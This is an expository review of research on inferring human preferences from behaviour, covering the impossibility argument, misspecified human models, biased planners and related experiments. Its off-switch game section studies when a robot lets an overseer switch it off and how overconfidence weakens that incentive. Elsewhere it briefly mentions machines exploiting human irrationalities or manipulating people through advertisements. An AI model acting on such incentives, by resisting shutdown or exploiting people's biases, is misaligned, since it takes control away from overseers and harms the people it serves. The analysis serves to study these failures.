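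Step 5 matters more than it may seem. Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy has a million bits and each extra instruction takes at most 100. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100, so the right pair could be simpler by up to 200 bits. That is tiny compared with a million, but under a prior that halves with each bit, it would make the right pair 2²⁰⁰ times as probable. But if the right pair needs 10,000 bits more than the policy, the degenerate pairs are far more probable. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft raised the related worry that if the constant is large, an enormous number of pairs count as "among the simplest".

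Step 4 is a problem even without step 5. Two minus signs might add ten bits, which would favour the shorter version by about 1,000 to one. But which version is shorter depends on how someone writes the program. Programmers write routines that minimise a cost about as readily as routines that maximise a score. An analyst who found a cost-minimising routine and mistook the costs for rewards would conclude that the man wants everything he is trying to avoid.

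Armstrong and Mindermann have three reasons for believing step 5. One is that the right pair has to specify a person's errors in detail. They cite an experiment on anchoring bias in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The right pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for a particular person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because in them the person loses either nothing or the same amount at every step.

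Their second reason is that people disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and the order of questions can affect how people describe their values. A particular division into wants and errors therefore seems to include information about whoever made it, and the man's policy doesn't contain that information. The third reason is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to make the division.

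### Could simplicity be enough after all?

Critics can accept the first four steps and still doubt the fifth. The right pair is complex, but so is the policy, and the shortest program for the policy may work by applying the right planner to the right reward function. In that case, the degenerate pairs would contain the right pair plus some extra instructions, so a search that started with the shortest programs would find the right pair first.

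The right pair contains information missing from the policy, but it could still be simple. A program that prints a billion digits of the square root of 2 can be far shorter than the digits, even though it contains a method for calculating roots that isn't in the digits. The long search for a simple method is also weak evidence against a simple pair, since no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output.

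A defender of step 5 can reply that the right pair has to produce both the policy and a complete account of the man's errors. That takes a longer program unless there is a short way to calculate the errors from the policy. The reviewer had called the assumption behind step 5 unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's later explanation convincing. But the critics dispute whether such a short way exists.

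Another reason to believe step 5 seems stronger. The AI researcher Christiano points out that people's decisions come from a messy collection of processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce, not from a rational agent with some noise added. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would then probably resemble a brain, or the process that builds one, and might have no parts that correspond to a planner and a reward function. This makes step 5 likely but doesn't prove it.

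Critics also object that the argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, but one could instead propose blank initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. That law is the counterpart of the indifferent planner, yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. The two cases differ because physicists can apply the same laws to new initial conditions in every experiment, where a list of past events would not help. An analyst sees the man's planner applied only to his own reward function, so cannot check what it would do with another.

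Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair is just "0", but they would need to know the right pair already. Taking running time into account doesn't help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one could use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half. In an introduction to Armstrong's essay on the theorem, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He takes it as suggestive evidence, not proof, that the simplicity penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

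### Experiments, brains and speech

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) uses the example of someone bidding for chocolate to test whether an experiment could separate wants from mistakes. Suppose the person bids £3 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sweet", and £1 for dark chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sour". The bids also move towards any number the auctioneer has just mentioned.

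The person may prefer milk chocolate. Or they may prefer dark, but the pleasant word "sweet" adds £2 to one bid by mistake and "sour" takes £2 off the other. Or they may prefer dark but enjoy chocolate more when it has a nice description. The effect of the auctioneer's number on the bids may likewise be a bias, or the person may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. Combining these explanations gives six pairs of wants and biases, all of which lead to the same bids.

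An experimenter could let the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming prices near that number should pick a low one, to have that pleasure and pay less. Someone with a bias might pick the price they had in mind anyway. But a bidder who does this can still be described as fully rational, with a taste for picking such numbers. This sounds contrived because we already know that people like money and don't usually have such tastes. Armstrong argues that a machine doesn't get this knowledge from the bids.

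Looking inside the person helps less than one might expect. Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program we know. It presses button 0 until somebody presses button X, then presses button 1 until somebody presses X again, and so on. The machine might want to press button 0, in which case pressing X is like forced brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, in which case pressing X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys pressing.

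Armstrong and Mindermann do give a case where the program helps. Alice has an excellent poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even better, and she calls. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, so she seems to want the money. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is *below* one half, so she seems to want Bob to win, perhaps because she is attracted to him. The two programs lead to the same call for opposite reasons. But the parts of a brain have no labels, and we can tell the programs apart only if labels such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean.

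Speech raises the same difficulty. If the man says "I wish I'd had the salad", those words are part of his policy, and every compatible pair already predicts them. He may be sincere, or he may be trying to impress his doctor. Most people would trust him, often rightly, but doing so requires an assumption about how his words relate to his wants.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested using obvious cases. People who pick up a kitchen knife usually make a sandwich rather than stab themselves, so we can reject any reward function on which they would have preferred to stab themselves. Armstrong agrees that such judgements exclude many absurd pairs, but he thinks that many wrong pairs simpler than the right one would remain, and that anyone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the right pair by hand. The commenter thought that a few judgements might be enough. The theorem doesn't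 settle this, but it does show that each judgement adds something that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions, and a later section discusses where they might come from.

### Same predictions, different help

In many sciences, it would hardly matter if two theories always made the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour general relativity over this theory, but engineers could use either one to build the same satellites.

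A machine that helps people has to tell wants from mistakes, as the office worker's expense forms showed. It should order the man cake if he loves cake, but salad if he has no willpower. In a discussion of the angel example, one commenter imagines a coffee drinker who would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without coffee. An analyst who treats the coffee as a mistake might help the person cut down. But another analyst could treat *not taking heroin* as a mistake, since people who try heroin often behave as if they want more. Both analysts could predict behaviour perfectly.

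Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that AI systems trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and optimise for them. Correctly identifying the irrationalities is also dangerous, because a system that knows them can exploit them.

The machine's own actions can also produce the analyst's data. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases also fit the explanation that the advertisements overrode what people wanted, and only that explanation gives the machine a reason to stop.

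### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano reached a similar difficulty from a practical direction. In his "easy goal inference problem", an analyst has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" only because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power, yet Christiano considered it wide open.

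The theorem applies to an analyst who assumes nothing about the planner. Christiano allows any assumptions that work, so his problem could have a solution. He thinks one already exists in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

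Christiano explains that a perfectly accurate model of an expert lets a machine match the expert but not outperform them. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard, and only a model of the expert's errors can specify that. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he writes, "it's the main affair." The usual method of improving a model until it predicts well doesn't identify which parts to keep. Christiano also doubts that people's errors would be any easier to describe than all of their behaviour.

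### Utility that fits everything

Economists have argued about a related problem for much longer. In one version of rational choice theory, people maximise explicit payoffs, such as money in an experiment. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, considers this version refuted. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people in experiments often behave differently, seemingly because they also care about fairness and custom.

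The other claim is that people maximise utility, which nobody can observe. Hodgson argues that no behaviour could refute this claim. Some people choose a certain $10 over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. A theorist can explain this by assuming that they dislike risk. A diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may seem inconsistent, but perhaps he saw a television report about mad cow disease in between. Circumstances are never exactly the same twice, so if utility can depend on them, no series of choices is inconsistent.

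Hodgson complains that utility maximisation is flexible enough to fit any behaviour and so explains nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair gives a short proof of this flexibility, because the reward R_π makes any behaviour optimal. Their anti-greedy pair shows that "everybody minimises utility" fits just as well. Hodgson also insists that utility maximisation is not true by definition, since people might not be maximising anything. The indifferent pair describes such a person, who behaves exactly like the maximiser. A machine that relied on a theory this flexible would also help people make their mistakes more efficiently.

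The theory becomes testable once we restrict what people can want. If utility depends only on the dish, a diner who orders steak on Monday and fish on Tuesday must value them equally, and should then choose the cheaper one whenever the prices differ. This prediction could easily be false. But the restriction is a claim about diners that doesn't follow from the idea of maximising utility.

The same gap appears when economists use choices to judge what is good for people. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that such conclusions depend on "something beyond observed choices and the rationality hypothesis", even before anyone allows for mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises a popular way of allowing for them, in which economists treat choices that violate reasonable assumptions about rationality as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if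 nothing had distorted their reasoning.

How much an analyst can recover depends on how much they assume about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If the analyst assumes only that these people's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, the analyst can learn which action they prefer in each state but, in general, nothing more. The analyst could then tell that the man in the canteen prefers cake, but not whether he would be nearly as happy with salad. If the analyst also assumes noisily rational choice, they can estimate the rewards themselves, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state.

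## How much a wrong human model costs

Any human model used to infer what people want will differ somewhat from how they really behave, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. If the error in the inferred reward shrinks along with the error in the model, better psychology will steadily improve the inferences. But if a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred reward, improving the model may not help much until it is perfect.

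### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that both can happen. They measured the error in a human model by its divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what the person does to the probability the model gives it. If the office worker puts off 80% of expense forms and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.026. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true reward parameters and the ones that best fit the data.

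When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the setting of a dial, even a slightly wrong model can lead to a large error. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues constructed a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest possible. If the parameters have no limit, the error has no limit either.

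In a version of their example, someone sets a heating dial between 0 and 1. The person likes the cold but is strangely drawn to a small range of settings next to 1. The analyst sees a single setting, exactly 1, and concludes that the person likes heat. The range is so narrow that the person hardly ever lands in it, so the noisily rational model is almost perfect and goes badly wrong only at the one setting the analyst saw. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. A real person drawn to 1 would presumably be drawn to 0.95 as well.

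The good news is a bound that holds under a condition called strong log-concavity:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The likelihood then has a single peak, and a small change in the model can't move it far. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. This seems natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. But Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a small grid in which going up is best if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. If someone goes up, their reward could be in either range,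 and a small error in the model might determine which range fits better.

A test of the bound used simulated people in grids with lava, a nearby stopping place worth 1 and a distant goal worth 3. Every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about the future. The analyst assumed they had neither bias and estimated the distant goal's value. The error in this estimate grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

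Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and had the analyst infer the pad's location from the network's behaviour. The analyst modelled the human as a mixture of a near-perfect pilot and the imitation. The more weight the model gave to the imitation, the closer the inferred location was to the real one, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the location.

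These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. The analyst had only one number to infer, and the mixture moved the model straight towards the truth, a direction that someone modelling real people doesn't know. The guarantee can also be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues' limit on the divergence has (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) in the denominator, where γ₁ is the assumed factor and γ₂ the real one. In a grid with five actions and rewards of up to 4, factors of 0.98 and 0.97 give a limit of about 670. The squared error in the goal's value could not exceed 9 in their tests, so this limit is informative only if c is above about 150.

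### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used two standards for whether an inferred reward function is usable. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others. They assumed unlimited data and asked which errors in the planner can never make the inferred reward function unusable.

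| Planner the analyst assumes | How the person really differs | Best policies guaranteed? | Full ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Another level of noise, λ | Yes | Yes |
| Noisily rational | Another kind of noise, but the best action is still the most common | Yes | No |
| Noisily rational | The best action is not the most common | No | No |
| Optimal | Any difference | No | No |
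| Any standard planner | Another discount factor | No | No |
| Any standard planner | Other beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

The office worker example illustrates the rows on noise. With every λ tried earlier, the estimated cost of delay was below 4, the cost of doing a form at once, so an analyst who uses the wrong λ still gives the right advice. This no longer holds if the worker is a procrastinator, because the worker's most common action is then not the best one.

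A wrong λ can still do harm if the size of a reward matters. Putting off a form saves the worker 1.39 if λ is 1 but only 0.28 if λ is 5. Suppose an assistant program can arrange the delay only by bothering a colleague, which counts as a loss of 1. It should arrange the delay if λ is 1 but not if λ is 5.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (November 2026) put an upper limit on a loss of this kind. They score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the size of the rewards affects how much randomness is worthwhile. If the person's λ differs from the assumed one by a fraction d, and d is not too large, the loss is at most d² times a constant that depends on the rewards and the environments, so the limit for a 20% error is four times the limit for a 10% error. Their method chooses the environments in which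 to observe people, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, but even unlimited demonstrations would not remove the loss from a wrong λ. The result is compatible with the table, because a wrong λ doesn't change how policies rank by reward alone.

### Discount factors and false beliefs

A pass-or-fail standard treats a slightly wrong reward function the same as a useless one. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct advice, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses it by measuring the distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred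 function at that distance from the true one is roughly as good as one picked at random. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred function about 0.5 away from the true one.

The proof works by shifting rewards in time. Suppose someone can walk to a café by road, which is worth 0, or through a park, and the analyst correctly works out that the park is better by 1. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the walker's is really 0.89. One reward function that fits gives 1 for entering the park and 0 for leaving it. Another gives −899 for entering and 1,000 for leaving, since −899 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1. With the walker's real discount factor, the first function still makes the park better by 1, but the second makes it worse by 9. An analyst who chose the second function would fit the walker's behaviour perfectly but give the wrong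 advice.

The example depends on large rewards that nearly cancel out. If the analyst knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the error could be at most 0.1 and the advice would be right. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. But then the analyst needs to know something about what the person wants before trying to infer it.

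False beliefs about the environment can be just as harmful. Suppose someone thinks a floor is icy, so a step to the right will take them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. They value going straight right at −1 and going along either diagonal at 2. They expect a step to the right to be worth 1 on average, so they take it. The floor is actually dry, and they go straight right. An analyst who assumes they knew the floor was dry concludes that they like going straight right, when they dislike it. This example is adapted from Skalse and Abate, who proved that an arbitrarily small error about the environment can cause this kind of mistake.

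They also proved that the noisily rational model can't guarantee a good result if the observed frequencies are even slightly off. Someone who is almost indifferent might choose an option 50.1% of the time under one reward function and 49.9% of the time under its opposite, so a small error can reverse the inferred reward function. This result seems less worrying to me, because that person loses little from wrong advice. The distance doesn't reflect this, because it compares reward functions only after scaling them to the same size.

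Hong and colleagues found a bound that covers errors in the discount factor, yet an arbitrarily small error of this kind can be very harmful. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assumed that a single reward function fits the data best, while Skalse and Abate consider every function that fits and count the worst. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should hold. The experiments suggest that the worst case isn't typical when the analyst already knows nearly everything about the reward, as in finding a landing pad. The negative results seem to be the better guide when the analyst doesn't, as in working out what someone wants from their job.

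### More realistic planners

One response is to use a more accurate planner, but this may not be enough even if the planner is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever remove misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

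Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which the discount factor is constant. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone with k = 1 deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

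Exercising and going home each fit this person's preferences at some point in time, so there are several ways to define an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate turned these definitions into three planners and proved that behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the analyst uses the right planner. But with exponential discounting, an analyst with the right noisily rational planner can recover the full ranking of policies. Switching to hyperbolic discounting can therefore correct an error in a model of people but leave more doubt about what they want.

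Other biases can make a person's wants easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found in simulations that an analyst who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, a far-sighted walker on the way to a well-paid job passes a café whether or not they like coffee, while a short-sighted walker who looks only a few minutes ahead goes in if they like coffee. An analyst who knows the second walker is short-sighted learns something about their liking for coffee, but nothing about how much they value the job.

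An analyst who doesn't know about the bias would conclude that the coffee is worth nearly as much as the job. *Human irrationality* compared an analyst who knew each person's bias with one who always assumed noisy rationality. Using the wrong model of how a person plans made the inferences worse by much more than they varied from one bias to another. So the analyst's knowledge of a person's bias may matter more than how irrational the person is.

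### People who are trying to teach

People may also behave differently because they know that a machine is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan call a person literal if they simply pursue what they want, and pedagogic if they choose their actions to teach a robot that expects literal behaviour. The robot can assume either kind of person, so it can be wrong in two ways, and Milli and Dragan asked which is worse.

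Suppose a man takes one piece of fruit from a bowl of apples and bananas. A robot initially thinks he is equally likely to eat only apples or to like both fruits. A literal man who likes both takes an apple half the time, so if the robot assumes the man is literal and sees him take an apple, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to his eating only apples. A pedagogic man who likes both takes a banana to show the robot that he likes both. If the robot assumes the man is pedagogic and sees him take an apple, it is therefore certain that he eats only apples.

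The robot can then throw the bananas away, which gains 1 if he never eats them and loses 5 if he does. After seeing him take an apple, the literal robot keeps the bananas and the pedagogic robot throws them away. If he is literal, the pedagogic robot's average is −0.75, because half the time it gains 1 and a quarter of the time it loses 5. The literal robot gets 0 whether he is literal or pedagogic.

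Milli and Dragan proved that a pedagogic robot with a literal person always does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The reason, leaving aside ties, is a chain of best replies in a game where the two share a payoff:

1. A pedagogic person gives the best reply to a literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot.
2. A literal robot gives the best reply to a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

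A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet therefore has a reason to assume the literal kind. Like the pedagogic robot, the level-3 driver who waits for a level-1 pedestrian overestimates how strategically the other person is thinking.

### The off-switch game

A wrong human model can also affect whether a machine lets people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a robot has a plan but doesn't know how good the plan is for a human overseer. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the overseer decide whether to switch it off.

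Suppose the plan is worth +10 with a probability of 0.7 and −10 with a probability of 0.3. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who never made mistakes would allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring would be worth 7. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

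This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. The robot therefore needs a model of the human to decide whether to defer, though here the model is a single number.

An error in the robot's estimate of e reduces its average payoff only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 0.3. A robot that estimates e at 0.2 when it is really 0.05 still defers, as it should. But if it estimates 0.4 when e is really 0.1, it acts at once and gets 4 on average instead of 6. If it estimates 0.1 when e is really 0.4, it defers and gets 3 instead of 4. This second mistake loses less and leaves the overseer in control. The true value of e may also depend on the plan. People in Zhu and colleagues' experiments chose more randomly in harder games, so an overseer will probably make more mistakes about plans that are hard to judge.

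More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, the robot should defer when the overseer's error rate e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan, for example, should defer only to an overseer who makes mistakes less than 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same pattern, in which a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make robots uncertain about how good their own actions are.

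The calculation also depends on the stakes. If a bad plan is worth −100, acting at once is worth −23, so the best alternative to deferring is to switch off, which is worth 0. Deferring is now worth 7 − 37e, so it is better than switching off if e is below about 19%. A robot that switches off because it underestimates its overseer misses some good plans but doesn't carry out any bad ones.

Later work has made the game more realistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends it to situations that the players can't fully observe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of states, in each of which an AI system chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight. The original game is a special case. The robot in the original game defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants, whereas the AI system in the newer one defers because of the rewards it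 has learned to expect from asking and from acting alone. The system may then not need an explicit estimate of e, but what it learns about asking presumably still depends on how well the overseers it trained with made their decisions.

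## Where the missing assumptions can come from

To tell an office worker's wants from the worker's mistakes, an analyst has to add something to the record of what the worker did. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers, philosophers and economists have all proposed additions. Each one combines something the analyst stipulates with something evidence can settle:

| Source of the assumption | What the analyst stipulates | What evidence can then settle |
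|---|---|---|
| A documented bias | The form of the bias | Its strength, and what the person wants |
| Tasks with an obvious goal | What the person wants in those tasks, and that they plan the same way elsewhere | How the person plans |
| A limit on how badly people choose | The limit | A range of possible wants |
| The person's own judgement | When to believe it | Which choices were mistakes |
| A rule for counting choices | Which choices count | Which options the person consistently picks |

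### Biases written into the planner

The most direct approach is to take a bias that psychologists have documented and write it into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this with hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They also distinguished naive people, who don't expect their own changes of mind, from sophisticated people, who do.

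In a simplified version of their example, Alice can eat at a doughnut shop three steps from home or at a vegetarian café five steps away, on a route that passes the shop. A doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later. The café is worth 6 on arrival and another 6 one step later. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its size. At home, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the café 6/6 + 6/7, or about 1.9, so Alice sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café, now two steps away, only 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5, so she goes in. Because she is naive, she didn't foresee this when she left home.

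Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she knows she would give in at the door. A seven-step detour to the café is worth 6/8 + 6/9, or about 1.4, which is slightly better than ending up with the doughnut, so she takes it.

An analyst with this planner can infer people's preferences from their behavior. Alice's path suggests either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and prefers the café, though not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In one test, a diner ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. An analyst whose model leaves out hyperbolic discounting would conclude that the diner prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. Under the full model, the probability that the diner prefers the café is 0.59, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same three lunches also thought the diner preferred it.

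This is modest support. With so few people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split, and the 0.59 rises if the analyst assumes beforehand that people are less noisy. The diner is also imaginary and has no real wants to check against, so the test measures only agreement with onlookers. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. In another of their experiments, onlookers weren't told what the diner knew. Some explained the detour as a trip to a noodle shop that turned out to be closed, which means the same walk can be explained by either self-control or a false belief.

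People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people who plan a few steps, act, and then plan again, so they sometimes get stuck or have to turn back. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues added slips and mistaken goals, such as stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear".

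In one maze, a figure uses a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. Onlookers recognise at the first door that the figure wants the red gem. A noisily rational model instead shifts towards inferring that the goal is the yellow gem, because the figure can still reach that one. Across 16 such animations, the new model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. It did slightly worse than simpler models when the figure only took a few false steps.

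*Human irrationality* gives a similar example. A rational person stays away from a hole regardless of the rewards near it, while an optimist heads for the larger reward. The optimist's choice therefore reveals which reward is larger.

### Attention and foresight

In a model by Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver plans with only some of the objects on the road in mind. The probability that the driver considers the set of objects C is proportional to

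e^(V(C) − n(C) + H(C))

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan would really turn out, n(C) is the number of objects in C, and H(C) represents habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, might tend to ignore ice.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid and tried to recover their habits from their routes. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers notice parked cars whatever their habits, so their routes contain little evidence of those habits. When the researchers assumed that drivers paid full attention and fitted a liking for ice instead, the resulting driver was noisier than the original and sometimes missed the goal. They allowed only a few kinds of reward, so a more flexible reward function might have fitted better.

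Banerjee and colleagues recovered three habits of attention from 12 minutes of driving in a more realistic simulator. But they assumed they already knew what the drivers wanted, and they did not test the method on human drivers.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, had data from people. In one game, 52 people crossed a road as pedestrians, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The researchers assumed that people want the same things throughout a game but look further ahead in some situations than in others. For the crossing, they trained four planners that add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and estimate whatever comes later. They then learned from the recordings how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They tested the result on roads and traffic that they had left out of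 the training:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly, crossing | Moves predicted correctly, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Foresight varies by situation | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation without any rewards | 69% | 79% |

Letting foresight vary clearly helps to predict what people do, though imitation predicts it better. Whether it helps to infer what they want is less clear. The new rewards correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway, and repeated runs of the new method agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.80 and 0.87. The more realistic planner therefore improved the predictions a good deal but changed the inferred wants little, and there is no independent record of what the players wanted to check them against.

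Some outside evidence supports the foresight estimates. Players who described themselves as more impulsive seemed to change their foresight more when a car was near. This link was fairly clear on the highway, after allowing for players' scores, but could have been due to chance at the crossing.

### Planners learned from obvious goals

An analyst who doesn't know which bias a person has might learn it from a task where the person's wants are obvious. Suppose the office worker finds £10 now exactly as attractive as £20 next month. Nearly everybody wants more money, so the analyst might conclude that the worker halves the value of later amounts. If the same halving applies to the expense forms, the harm from delay is about 5.2, and the assistant program should send a reminder. But this only works if the worker treats later tedium like later money and didn't simply need cash this week.

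*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids. Some were hyperbolic discounters, some were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of them also chose partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to predict how these simulated people would behave given their rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in 1,000 new grids.

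They scored each method by how much of the possible reward a machine would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards:

| How the network got its planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on optimal behaviour | 67% |
| Trained on noisily rational behaviour | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started near optimal, then learned together with the rewards | 86% |
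| Learned together with the rewards, with no such start | 3% |

Learning the planner therefore gained about 10 percentage points over assuming noisy rationality. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation loses about as much. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the learned network managed 87%. The exact calculation also did better for every biased person who chose without noise, although it assumed no bias. For some people who chose noisily, it did much worse, earning only 9% in the worst cases. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers need a compromise between learning biases and assuming them.

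The method in the bottom row of the table predicted the perfect planner's moves in new grids better than any other, with 72% correct against 64% for the version that started near optimal. But the rewards it inferred were nearly useless, because nothing in its training favoured the assumption that people pursue what they want over the assumption that they avoid it.

Learning from known rewards also requires that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people often use a rule of thumb for one task but not for another.

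A more limited version has worked with people. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that people choose well given their beliefs but have false beliefs about what their actions do. They asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Because the researchers knew where each player was supposed to land, they could infer what the player thought the controls did. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did.

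The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where a player expected each action to lead and chose the action that would really lead there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions was 5.3 out of 7 with the assistant and 2.8 without it.

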